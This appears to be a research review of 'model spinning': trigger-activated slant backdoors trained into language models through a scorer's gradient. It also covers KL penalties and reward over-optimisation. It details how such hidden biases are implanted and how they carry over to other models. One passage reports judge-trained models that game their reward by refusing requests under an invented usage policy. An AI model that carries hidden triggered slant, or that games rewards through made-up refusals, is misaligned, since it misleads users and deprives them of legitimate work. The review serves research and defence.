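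*Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training* (Renard, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) uses the scorer's gradient only to find candidate edits. The language model writes several texts, and the gradient at each one estimates how the score would change for every possible swap of a single token. The method takes the most promising swaps, skips any token the language model gives a probability below 1 in 10,000, and runs the scorer on the altered texts. An altered text replaces the original only if its actual score is higher, and an ordinary GRPO update follows. A misleading gradient therefore wastes a few runs of the scorer but can't by itself cause a bad text to be rewarded. Some bias remains because the model didn't sample the altered texts itself.

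The experiment used Qwen3-14B, which had to write eight tokens connecting the opening of a story to a later passage. The score was the probability that a frozen copy of the same model gave to the result. Across five training runs, with the same number of scored texts per step, the best of eight samples consistently scored higher than with GRPO alone, and the samples stayed more varied. The average score was about the same, with GRPO slightly ahead in some runs. For steering opinion, the average matters more than the best sample, since a slant has to show up across a model's ordinary outputs.

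## Slant that appears only when a chosen name is mentioned

Model spinning combines a scorer's gradient with a trigger, such as a chosen name. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov introduced the idea in 2021 and published the full study at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022. Their models are now outdated, since the largest had 406 million weights and none was a chat model. The study is still the main evidence on this kind of slant because it defined the idea and measured it on several tasks.

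### A test that many outputs can pass

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model and that a trigger switches on. In an ordinary backdoor, the behaviour is a wrong answer fixed in advance. A classifier might label every review that mentions a certain director as positive, even one that calls the film unwatchable. Earlier backdoors in text-writing models similarly made the model insert a fixed sentence or replace a particular word with a wrong translation, whatever the surrounding text was about. Comparing the output with the planted answer is enough to check whether such a backdoor works.

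Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov replaced the planted answer with a test on the output, which they call a meta-backdoor:

$$t^*_{meta}: \mathcal{Y} \to \{0, 1\}$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of texts the model could write. The function returns 1 for a text with the desired property and 0 for any other. If the goal is positive summaries, the function runs a sentiment scorer on the summary and returns 1 when the label is "positive". Thousands of summaries could pass, so the model can produce one that fits the article.

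A spun model must do its main task well and also pass this test whenever the trigger appears. The test does not use the article, so a cheerful summary passes even if it makes no sense. Only the other terms in the training loss keep the summary based on the article.

The trigger also has to be a word that occurs naturally in other people's writing, such as the name of a politician or a company. Anyone who could edit each article before it was summarised could add the slant there and wouldn't need a spun model. A spun summariser therefore has to work on articles written by others, where the name may appear in the first sentence or in a quotation near the end.

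### Slant without slanted examples

The study's training data contained no slanted summaries. For each article, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made a copy in which they replaced a name found in both the article and its human-written summary with the trigger, leaving the rest of the summary unchanged. The pressure towards positive wording came entirely from the scorer, through pseudo-words.

They also tried putting the trigger at a random place in the article and leaving the summary unchanged. The model still learned the slant, with 60.5% positive summaries against 65.3% for the first method. But it also learned never to name the person the slant was meant to favor, probably because no summary in its training data contained the trigger.

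If the scorer supplies the slant, the method should work for a name that no one has written about. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this with three joke names: Mark De Man, Marsha Mellow and Sal Manilla. With these as triggers, the share of positive summaries rose from 41.2% to between 62.8% and 69.1%, as much as it did for many famous names.

### Models, scorers and comparisons

The study covered three tasks. Most of the experiments used BART for summarisation, mainly on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with very short summaries (204,045 for training and 11,332 for testing). GPT-2 continued news texts. Two Marian models, with about 75 million weights each, translated German and Russian into English.

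Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used existing classifiers as scorers, except for a second sentiment scorer that they trained for the GPT-2 experiments. Both sentiment scorers were trained on the same Yelp reviews. The toxicity scorer had separate labels for general toxicity and for insults. The entailment scorer predicted whether a text implied a given hypothesis, such as "success". The usual trigger was "Bolshevik", but for the translation models it was the German and Russian abbreviations for the Soviet Union.

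Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov evaluated the models by differential testing, which compares outputs for inputs that differ only in the trigger. For each test article they produced three outputs:

- the spun model's output for the article without the trigger
- the spun model's output for the article with the trigger
- the original model's output for the article with the trigger

Comparing the first two sets of outputs shows how the trigger affects the spun model. The third is needed because a word like "Bolshevik" might change the tone of any model's summary. For each set, they reported the share of outputs that the scorer gave the desired label, along with a standard quality measure, ROUGE for summaries and BLEU for translations. BLEU counts the sequences of one to four words shared with a human translation.

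### Results on the three tasks

With the trigger present, the share of positive XSum summaries rose from 41.2% for the original model to 65.3% for the spun one. ROUGE-1 fell from 41.7 to 40.2. Without the trigger, the spun model's figures were 40.3% and 41.9, almost the same as the original's. The other goals gave a similar picture:

| Desired label | Original model | Spun model with trigger | Change in points |
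|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 41.2% | 65.3% | +24.1 |
| Negative | 58.8% | 73.6% | +14.8 |
| Toxic | 31.3% | 48.9% | +17.6 |
| Insult | 8.0% | 21.4% | +13.4 |
| Implies "success" | 14.6% | 43.4% | +28.8 |
| Implies "disaster" | 9.3% | 47.6% | +38.3 |

For four of the six goals, more than half of the summaries still failed the test. Spinning a summariser changed the odds of a slanted summary, often by a lot, but any one summary could easily lack the slant. The more demanding "success" goal also reduced quality more than positive sentiment did, lowering ROUGE-1 by 2.9 points rather than 1.5.

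The toxicity result is hard to interpret because the scorer labelled nearly a third of the original model's summaries of BBC news as toxic. It was evidently responding to grim subjects as well as abuse, so some of the increase may come from summaries that focus on violence. More generally, the scorer that supplied the training signal also measured the results. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left studies of how people react to such text for future work.

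GPT-2 had the largest shift, to 94% or 97% positive depending on the scorer. Its perplexity rose from 26.3 to 29.4 with the first scorer and to 30.9 with the second. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 26 means it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 26 equally likely tokens. These increases are small, but the generated text became much worse. The two printed samples use "fantastic" seven times, and in one of them South Africa's president "has fantastic protection measures". Perplexity doesn't reflect this decline because it measures how well the model predicts existing articles, not the quality of what it writes. The sentiment scorer evidently didn't penalize the repetition either.

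Translation lost the most quality. The German–English model's BLEU score fell from 39.4 to 32.1, while the share of outputs with the desired sentiment rose from 31.2% to 53.6%. For Russian–English, BLEU fell from 29.7 to 25.2 and the share rose from 34.5% to 48.1%. BLEU therefore fell by 19% and 15%, whereas ROUGE-1 for XSum summaries fell by less than 4%, though percentages from different metrics are only roughly comparable. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that this was because the texts were short, so changing one word could alter the meaning. They also had to insert the trigger at random, because they couldn't match a name in a German sentence with the same string in the English one. The mismatched tokenizers added to the difficulty, and a translator has less room for slant than a summariser.

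### What changed in the summaries

The summaries of an article about an escaped lion satisfied the scorer in different ways. The positive version added an adjective, "badass". The version trained for negative sentiment added the fact that the lion had escaped "a week after a woman was mauled by a lion". The article does report that fatal attack, but it happened at a different park, near Johannesburg, and the article doesn't connect the two lions. The article supports each part of the summary, but a reader could easily conclude that the escaped lion had attacked the woman.

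The other versions were cruder. The model trained for general toxicity wrote of "a rapist lion", and the one trained for insults called the lion lazy, though the article supports neither description. The "lazy lion" summary still had the highest ROUGE-1 of all the versions, at 56.2. The "rapist lion" summary scored 52.4, the original model's plain summary 47.6, and the negative summary, which included a real fact, 42.9. One absurd adjective in a conventional sentence lowers ROUGE very little, while an added clause about something the human summary left out lowers it more. The small drop in ROUGE across the test set is therefore weak evidence that the slanted summaries were accurate.

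Summaries of a second article, about an election campaign in the Scottish town of Livingston, contained plainer errors. The positive summary described "a strong sense of optimism" in the town but placed the town on the banks of the River Clyde, which the article never mentions. The "success" version stated that the Labour Party had won the general election, but the article describes a campaign still under way, in a seat the Scottish National Party had won comfortably two years earlier.

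The best example of slant without invention comes from the 2021 version of the study, in which the model summarised an article about floods in central Europe that had killed at least 13 people. Without the trigger, the summary described the evacuation of about 1,000 people from the Bavarian town of Deggendorf, but with the trigger it described firefighters rescuing four farmers. The article does report the rescue, so the second summary is more positive only because it covers a different event. A reader who saw only that summary could not tell that it was slanted.

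### Inputs that resist the slant

About 35% of the triggered XSum summaries were not positive. One of the two main reasons Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give is the position of the trigger, which affects how strongly the model responds. Training could reduce this problem if the name always appeared in the same place, but its position varies in articles written by other people.

The other reason is that some articles are too grim to summarize positively. No summary of a fatal house fire can be both coherent and positive unless the article also contains something like a rescue. No acceptable summary of such an article passes the definition's test, so the model has to give up either the slant or the quality. Sometimes it gives up the quality. According to the 2021 version, some outputs were ungrammatical strings of positive words unrelated to the article. Where the original summary was already positive,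 spinning had nothing to change.

The choice of name also mattered, in a way that is hard to explain. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained summarisers for fifteen triggers: frequent words, frequent word pairs, rare words, rare pairs and the invented names. The increases in positive summaries fell into two groups with nothing in between:

| Increase in positive summaries | Triggers |
|---|---|
| 21.6 to 29.5 points | Twitter, Mercedes, Michael, Mozilla, Bale Group, Mark De Man, Marsha Mellow, Sal Manilla |
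| 8.4 to 11.3 points | Crystal Palace, Prime Minister, United Nations, Studebaker, Minsky, Westminster Bank, David Attenborough |

Neither frequency nor length explains the split, because Mozilla and Studebaker were both rare words but fell into different groups, as did the rare pairs Bale Group and Westminster Bank. The first group also lost more ROUGE-1, roughly 1.5 to 2.4 points against 0.8 to 1.0 in the second. Training may have settled on a different balance between slant and quality in different runs, which would make the split partly a matter of luck. The study reports only one result for each trigger, so the effect of a name can't be separated from the variation between runs. All the triggers were proper nouns. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suspected that common nouns would be harder to use because they appear in so many contexts, but they didn't test any.

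Results varied even more between datasets. The number of passes in this table follows from the number of training steps, with four articles per step:

| Dataset | Passes through the training texts | Positive, original model | Positive, spun model with trigger | Change in ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum (chat dialogues) | 5.6 | 52.3% | 75.8% | −1.5 |
| XSum (BBC news) | 3.9 | 41.2% | 65.3% | −1.5 |
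| BIGPATENT (patents) | 2.3 | 83.6% | 91.7% | −0.2 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 1.4 | 42.7% | 54.3% | −1.3 |
| Newsroom (38 news publishers) | 0.4 | 48.9% | 51.3% | −3.7 |

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe the results on the other datasets as similar to those on XSum, which is too generous for Newsroom. There the model lost more than twice as much ROUGE-1 as on XSum and gained almost no slant. The patent result looks weak only because so many of the original summaries were already positive. Spinning closed about half of the remaining distance to 100% on patents, as it did on the dialogues. It closed about 40% on XSum, 20% on CNN/DailyMail and 5% on Newsroom. (The patent model also became much less positive without the trigger, a side effect of the loss that the next section takes up.)

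The weakest results came from the datasets that the model had been through the fewest times. On Newsroom, training stopped before the model had seen half of the articles. Fewer passes may partly explain the weaker results, but the datasets also differ in subject and summary length, and longer training doesn't always strengthen the slant. With "Twitter" as the trigger, the 2021 version reports that 69% of summaries were positive after the usual 200,000 steps on XSum. After 300,000 steps, only 49% were positive, although the summaries had improved, with ROUGE-1 on the same inputs recovering from 39.3 to 41.8.

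### A larger model

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's own comparison doesn't support their conjecture that newer and bigger models would spin even better. They spun BART-large, which has 406 million weights, and compared it with the 140-million-weight version used elsewhere in the study. The larger model wrote better summaries when the trigger was present, with a ROUGE-1 of 42.9 against 40.2, but its share of positive summaries rose by only 19.8 points, against 24.6 for the smaller model. It also lost more quality relative to its own starting point, 2.2 points of ROUGE-1 against 1.5.

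Results were worse in the earlier 2021 version, where only 51% of BART-large's summaries were positive with the trigger, compared with 69% of the smaller model's. The improvement between the two versions suggests that the settings matter a good deal, and a well-tuned large model might have overtaken the small one. Two sizes of one model are too few to establish a trend in either direction, especially for models thousands of times larger.

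### Slant passed on to other models

A spun model could also affect models that other people train. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured how much of the positive slant survived by three routes, all tested on XSum:

| Where the slant entered | Positive with trigger | Gain over the original model | Change in ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data containing a spun model's summaries | 53.7% | +12.5 points | −1.1 |
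| A general pre-trained model, later trained to summarise | 47.6% | +6.4 points | −3.6 |
| A finished summariser, later fine-tuned on clean data | 44.8% | +3.6 points | −0.3 |

Direct spinning had gained 24.1 points, so the three routes preserved about a half, a quarter and a seventh of the effect. The data route was the most effective, perhaps because the new model learned from slanted summaries throughout its training. In the other two cases, later training on ordinary summaries counteracted the slant. The pre-trained model gave an attacker the worst trade-off, with half the slant of the data route and three times the loss in ROUGE-1.

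With over 11,000 test articles, the smallest gain, 3.6 points, is too large to be explained by the choice of articles, though it might vary between training runs. It amounts to about one additional positive summary for every 28 articles that mention the name, which few readers would notice. Over very many such articles, the summaries would still slightly favour that name.

### Later work on instruction-following models

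The closest later repeat is in a paper on detection, *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It ran the released spinning code with a toxicity scorer and twenty triggers, among them "Trump", "Twitter" and "David Attenborough". Of the 160 models it spun, 40 were versions of GPT-2 trained on news, and 120 were trained to follow instructions using Alpaca, a public set of requests and responses. The largest of these, GPT-Neo and OPT, had 1.3 billion weights each, about three times as many as BART-large, and were trained with LoRA adapters.

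Zeng and colleagues extend scorer-based spinning from summarisers to models that follow instructions, a step towards chat models. But they built their models to test a detector, and they report detection rates. A detector can pick out a model that slants most of its answers or only some, so these rates don't show how the strength of the slant changes with model size or instruction training.

A search for later work found no study that uses a scorer's gradient to spin a modern chat model, though one may exist. The studies of chat models that it found implant slant through example texts. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave four chat models a negative stance towards one public figure by fine-tuning them on 100 slanted question-and-answer pairs and 100 ordinary pairs on other subjects. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026)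 compare topic-triggered attacks, including Virtual Prompt Injection, which also rely on examples.

The change probably happened because slanted examples have become easy to get. In 2021, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov called generating them automatically circular, which was fair at the time. Min and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write all of their training pairs. This removes the original argument for using a scorer, at least for anyone with access to a capable chat model. A scorer may still work better where the desired property is easier to measure than to demonstrate, or where the examples would carry over unwanted habits from the model that wrote them. Testing that would require spinning the same chat model once with a scorer and once with generated examples, then comparing the slant, the quality of the text and the effect on other subjects.

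## Loss functions that limit unwanted changes

A sentiment scorer does not take the article into account, so training on its rating alone destroys the summaries. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed this by training seven models with only two losses: the ordinary summarising loss for articles without the trigger and the scorer's loss for articles with it. When the trigger appeared, the scorer rated at least 99.5% of the summaries positive, but ROUGE-1 fell from 41.7 to between 0 and 1.8. Without the trigger, the summaries were about as good as the original model's (ROUGE-1 of 41.5 to 41.7) and about as positive.

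The spun models in the previous section avoided this collapse because their training included two more losses.

### The four-part spinning loss

The full loss is

$$\ell = \alpha\, L_{main}(x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{score}(x^*, z) + \frac{1}{c}\Big(\alpha\, L_{main}(x^*, \tilde{y}) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{score}(x, \bar{z})\Big)$$

Here $x$ is an article and $y$ its human summary, $x^*$ and $\tilde{y}$ are copies of the two with the trigger swapped in for another name, $z$ is the label the developer wants from the scorer, and $\bar{z}$ is the opposite label. The last column gives the weights that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used for GPT-2, with α = 0.9 and c = 4:

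| Term | Input | What lowers the loss | Weight | For GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Without the trigger | Matching the human text | α | 0.9 |
| 2 | With the trigger | Getting the desired label | 1 − α | 0.1 |
| 3 | With the trigger | Matching the human text | α/c | 0.225 |
| 4 | Without the trigger | Getting the opposite label | (1 − α)/c | 0.025 |

The third term keeps triggered summaries close to the article, but it also works against the slant because it rewards ordinary human summaries. The fourth term is meant to stop the slant from spreading to articles without the trigger.

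The coefficient α sets the balance between the main task and the scorer, and c sets the weight of the two compensating terms. These terms have the same weights as the first two terms when c = 1 and disappear when c = ∞, the setting that produced the seven broken models.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained 42 summarisers to be positive, combining six values of c with six fixed values of α and an algorithm that chooses α automatically. The automatic runs gave these results:

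| c | Positive with trigger | ROUGE-1 with trigger | Positive without trigger | ROUGE-1 without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.2% | 41.7 | 41.2% | 41.7 |
| 1 | 43.1% | 41.7 | 21.7% | 41.1 |
| 2 | 55.5% | 40.9 | 32.8% | 41.6 |
| 4 | 65.3% | 40.2 | 40.3% | 41.9 |
| 8 | 55.8% | 40.5 | 41.0% | 41.9 |
| 16 | 58.6% | 39.9 | 40.9% | 41.7 |
| ∞ | 99.5% | 1.8 | 40.8% | 41.5 |

At c = 1 the compensating terms are so strong that the trigger adds hardly any positivity compared with the original model, and summaries without the trigger become much more negative. The best compromise is c = 4, the value used for the summarisers in the previous section. None of the fixed settings matched both its slant and its ROUGE-1 on triggered articles. Some produced more slant but lower ROUGE-1. With α = 0.3 and c = 16, for example, 74.5% of triggered summaries were positive but ROUGE-1 was only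 33.7. Setting α = 0.99 with c between 1 and 4 produced almost no slant.

The table is also noisy. Weaker compensating terms should allow more slant, but the share of positive summaries drops by almost ten points between c = 4 and c = 8. With α fixed at 0.95, it drops from 73.6% to 54.4% between c = 8 and c = 16. Each setting had only one run, so these drops are probably due to chance, which may also partly explain why c = 4 did better than its neighbours.

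The main-task loss protects only the tokens it covers, so the scorer must not receive any others. Padding, described earlier, is the simplest case. A more damaging one arises when someone spins a general pre-trained model such as BART before it learns to summarise. Its training task is to fill in a small number of hidden tokens, and the main loss covers only those. If the scorer's loss covered the whole output, nothing would protect the remaining tokens, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report that the model then quickly degenerates. They therefore set the uncovered pseudo-words to zero:

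$$\mathrm{softmax}(\theta(x)) \times (y \neq \text{pad}) \times W_{emb}$$

The bracket equals 1 at positions the main loss covers and 0 elsewhere. The drawback is that the scorer has to score sentiment from a few scattered words.

### Choosing the balance at every step

Finding a good α by trial and error takes a training run for each value. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (Désidéri, 2012) instead computes new loss weights at every training step. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) adapted it to large neural networks.

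Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of two losses with respect to the model's weights. The algorithm looks for the shortest vector that mixes the two:

$$\min_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} \big\| \lambda g_1 + (1-\lambda) g_2 \big\|^2$$

Call the mixture $d$. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives $(g_1 - g_2)\cdot d = 0$, and solving for λ gives

$$\lambda = \frac{(g_2 - g_1)\cdot g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2}$$

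If the result is below 0 or above 1, the algorithm uses 0 or 1.

The shortest mixture is useful because of the condition $(g_1 - g_2)\cdot d = 0$, which means that $g_1 \cdot d$ and $g_2 \cdot d$ are equal. Both then equal $\|d\|^2$, which is positive unless $d$ is zero. A small step of size η against $d$ changes each loss by about −η times its gradient's dot product with $d$, so both losses fall, and by the same amount. (When the algorithm has to use 0 or 1, both still fall, though usually by different amounts.)

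Suppose a model has only two weights, with $g_1 = (2, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. The gradients conflict, because lowering the first loss means reducing the first weight and lowering the second means increasing it. Then $g_2 - g_1 = (-3, 1)$, the numerator is 3 + 1 = 4, the denominator is 9 + 1 = 10, and λ is 0.4. The mixture is

$$0.4 \times (2, 0) + 0.6 \times (-1, 1) = (0.2, 0.6)$$

The combined gradient's dot product with each loss's gradient is 0.4, so a step against it improves both losses equally. Equal weights would give (0.5, 0.5), which improves the first loss and leaves the second unchanged. A weight of 0.7 on the first loss would make the second worse. In this example, only weights between one third and one half on the first loss improve both.

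The loss with the longer gradient always gets the smaller weight, here 0.4 rather than 0.6. In spinning, λ corresponds to α, the summarising loss is the first loss, and the scorer's loss is the second.

The algorithm stops when the shortest mixture is zero, because no small step then improves both losses. Sener and Koltun call such a point Pareto stationary. A model is Pareto optimal if no other setting of its weights would lower one loss without raising another. Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto stationary, but a stationary point may not be optimal, just as a flat spot on a curve may not be its lowest point. The two conditions are equivalent if every loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl), but the losses of neural networks aren't.

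Even Pareto optimality is a weak guarantee. A model that summarises perfectly without any slant can be Pareto optimal, and so can one that writes gibberish the scorer rates as perfect, as long as improving either model on one loss would worsen it on the other. The algorithm also can't protect anything the losses don't measure. In the automatic run with c = ∞, it balanced the two remaining losses at every step, but ROUGE-1 on triggered articles still fell to 1.8 because neither loss measured the quality of those summaries.

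Another weakness comes from noise, because training estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. With a fixed weight, the errors cancel over many batches. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning*, point out that they don't cancel when the weight depends on the same noisy gradients, since the formula for λ is a ratio. In the example, suppose half of the batches give $g_2 = (2, 1)$ and the other half give $(-4, 1)$, so the average is still $(-1, 1)$. The algorithm sets λ = 1 for the first kind of batch and about 0.68 for the second, and its average mixture is about (1.03, 0.16) instead of (0.2, 0.6). Steps against that vector increase the second loss on average, even though the gradient estimates are correct on average.

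Earlier work avoided this bias by increasing the batch size during training. Fernando and colleagues instead keep a running average of each loss's gradient and compute the weights from those averages. In a small two-loss example with added noise, their method reached the set of Pareto-optimal points from all three starting positions, whereas three existing methods failed from some of them. Spinning used batches of only four articles, so its gradients were probably very noisy, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov don't measure how this affected α.

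### The KL penalty and its optimum

The compensating terms in the spinning loss use fixed targets, a human summary and a label. A KL penalty compares the model with a reference model instead, usually a frozen copy from before the training. The comparison uses the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

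Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to text $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The divergence is zero when the two models give every text the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Training maximises the average reward $r$ (the scorer's rating, for example) minus β times the divergence, so a larger β penalises departures from the reference more heavily.

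The best possible model for this objective has a simple formula. Raising the probability of a text $y$ slightly changes the objective at the rate $r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} - \beta$. At the optimum this rate must be the same for all texts, because otherwise shifting probability from one text to another would still bring a gain. The logarithm must therefore equal $r/\beta$ plus a constant, which gives

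$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026) gives a full derivation and notes that the optimum is unique because the objective is strictly concave.

As an example, take a model that has to complete "The council ... the plan" with one of three words:

| | Reference | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
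|---|---|---|---|---|
| "discussed" | 0.60 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| "hailed" | 0.10 | +1 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| "attacked" | 0.30 | −1 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Average reward | −0.20 | | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | | 0.18 | 0.69 |

At β = 1, the formula multiplies the three reference probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 0.37, then divides each product by their sum, 0.98. "Discussed" is still the most likely word. Halving β to 0.5 squares the multipliers, which makes "hailed" the most likely. At β = 0.1, "hailed" has a probability above 99.9%, and with no penalty, the optimum is to always write "hailed".

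In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this last outcome "distribution collapse". They stress that it would happen even with a perfect scorer, because maximising average reward means putting all the probability on the highest-scoring text. With the penalty, they argue, training resembles Bayesian updating, where the reference model is the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence. The updated model still produces a range of texts, with probabilities that depend on both the prior and the evidence. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe the penalty as a way to learn the new task together with everything the reference model could already do.

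The formula also shows how well the penalty keeps out gibberish. If a string is a million times less likely than an ordinary sentence under the reference model, its reward must be 13.8β higher for the two to become equally likely, because ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8. At β = 0.5, the difference is 6.9. A scorer that returns a probability between 0 and 1 can't produce a difference that large, but a scorer with unbounded output can.

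In practice, developers cannot compute the divergence over whole texts exactly, because the sum runs over every possible text. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes how they estimate it from the texts the model samples during training. Some developers subtract the estimate from the reward, and others add it to the loss.

### An early test with a sentiment reward

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied a KL penalty to nearly the same problem as GRADE, the sentiment experiment described earlier. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and used its log odds for "positive", which are unbounded, as the reward. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights received 32 to 64 tokens from a novel and wrote the next 24. They used PPO, the policy-gradient method, to adjust its weights.

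Without the penalty, the model wrote strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", whatever the story was about. Ziegler and colleagues say the penalty keeps the outputs varied, keeps them close to the kind of text on which the reward is reliable, and keeps them coherent and on topic, which the reward doesn't measure. As they let the model move further from the reference, the reward rose and the text became less natural.

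They also found that runs with the same β could end at quite different divergences from the reference. In some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β during training, raising it by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when it was below. The target was 8 nats in one test of the classifier reward and 10 nats in the sentiment experiments with human raters. Generating 60,000 texts and keeping the one with the highest score also gives a divergence of about 10 nats, so 10 nats is a generous allowance for 24 tokens.

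The penalty kept the model trained on the review classifier fluent, but it couldn't correct for the difference between an enthusiastic product review and a happy turn in a story. When asked to choose the more positive continuation, raters preferred a larger model trained on 5,000 human comparisons over the classifier's model in 77% of contexts.

A programming error that reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty showed the same limit more clearly. Training then rewarded the lowest-rated text while still favouring natural language. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and by morning the model wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues note that the output would usually have been incoherent if only the reward had been reversed. A KL penalty helps keep text fluent whether the slant being trained is harmful or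 harmless.

### Over-optimising a reward

Over-optimisation means pushing a score so far that the quality it stands for begins to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a large reward model with six billion weights stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, then trained a language model against the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For the simplest method, which writes $n$ texts and keeps the best, the large model's score followed

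$$R = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The peak is at $d = a/2b$, and beyond it each further gain in the small model's score makes the text worse. Larger reward models and more preference data made the decline less severe.

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty and found that it didn't raise the peak of the large model's score. That score depended only on how far the language model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect on it as stopping training early. At any given distance, the penalty did raise the small model's score, which widened the gap between measured and actual quality. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

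These findings are compatible with those of Ziegler and colleagues. A penalty can stop a model before it reaches gibberish, but it can't make the scorer more accurate within the distance it allows. The developer still has to decide how far the model may go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable improvement, which is roughly proportional to

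$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, extra distance brings no further improvement and risks over-optimisation. More data helps slowly: if every comparison is relevant to every prompt, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises their limit by only about a quarter. They checked the formula with reward models of up to four billion weights, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It applies to reward models trained on comparisons, so a sentiment classifier trained on labelled reviews would need its own test.

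*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that some recent methods omit the penalty so that the model can change more, while other work has found that a well-designed penalty improves both results and stability. The penalty can also do harm. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821 and cancelled a reduction in reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) that training had produced by itself. Staying close to a reference model helps only if the reference is better than the model that training would otherwise produce.

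Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that adding a KL penalty didn't improve their results. They used language models as scorers and checked them against a larger judge. Training against scorers that answered immediately produced the familiar pattern, in which the training score rose and the judge's score fell. Training against scorers that reasoned before answering led to high ratings from the larger judge too. But the trained models got these ratings by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and then declaring the refusal appropriate. In creative writing, one such model with eight billion weights won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

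*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds penalties for bad habits as they appear in the model's outputs during training. In counselling and creative writing, this allowed longer training and gave better, less formulaic responses than the reward model alone. Retraining the reward model on the same habits didn't prevent reward hacking and barely changed the reward model's accuracy, which went from 78.5% to 78.6%. A penalty of this kind might have caught the spun GPT-2's habit of writing "fantastic", but only after the habit had appeared, and checking every output takes extra computation.

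A developer can also change the reward. Balashankar and colleagues replace a response's raw score with the fraction of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. This calibrated reward can't exceed 1, and they found that it reduces reward hacking. It seems well suited to sentiment because a summary of a fatal fire would only need to be more positive than other summaries of that fire, which would weaken the pressure to write something cheerful and false.

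### Drift on articles without the trigger

The fourth term of the spinning loss is meant to keep ordinary outputs unchanged. But its target is the opposite label, so it reaches its minimum only when the scorer rates every trigger-free output negative. After spinning, the share of positive summaries from the patent summariser without the trigger fell from 83.6% to 44.3%. For GPT-2, the share of positive outputs fell from 48.3% to 34.8% with one scorer and from 39.6% to 32.5% with the other. The usual quality measures barely reflected the change, as ROUGE-1 for the patents fell by only 0.7 points and GPT-2's perplexity rose by only 0.3.

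The 36 summarisers with fixed values of α suggest that the fourth term caused this. Multiplying out its weight for each one gives a clear pattern, compared with 41.2% for the original model:

| Weight of the fourth term | Number of runs | Positive without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 to 0.7 | 17 | 20.7% to 30.5% |
| 0.0125 to 0.025 | 5 | 32.0% to 37.7% |
| 0.0006 to 0.01 | 8 | 40.4% to 41.2% |
| 0 | 6 | 40.8% to 41.3% |

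The other terms don't explain the pattern. The third term has nearly its full weight when α = 0.99 and c = 1, and the second term has its largest weight when α = 0.3 and c = ∞, yet neither run drifted. The results for the toxicity models support the same conclusion. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained these models without the fourth term because the scorer has no "non-toxic" label. They mention a slight effect on trigger-free inputs, but the general-toxicity model's summaries of those inputs were labelled toxic 31.3% of the time both before and after training.

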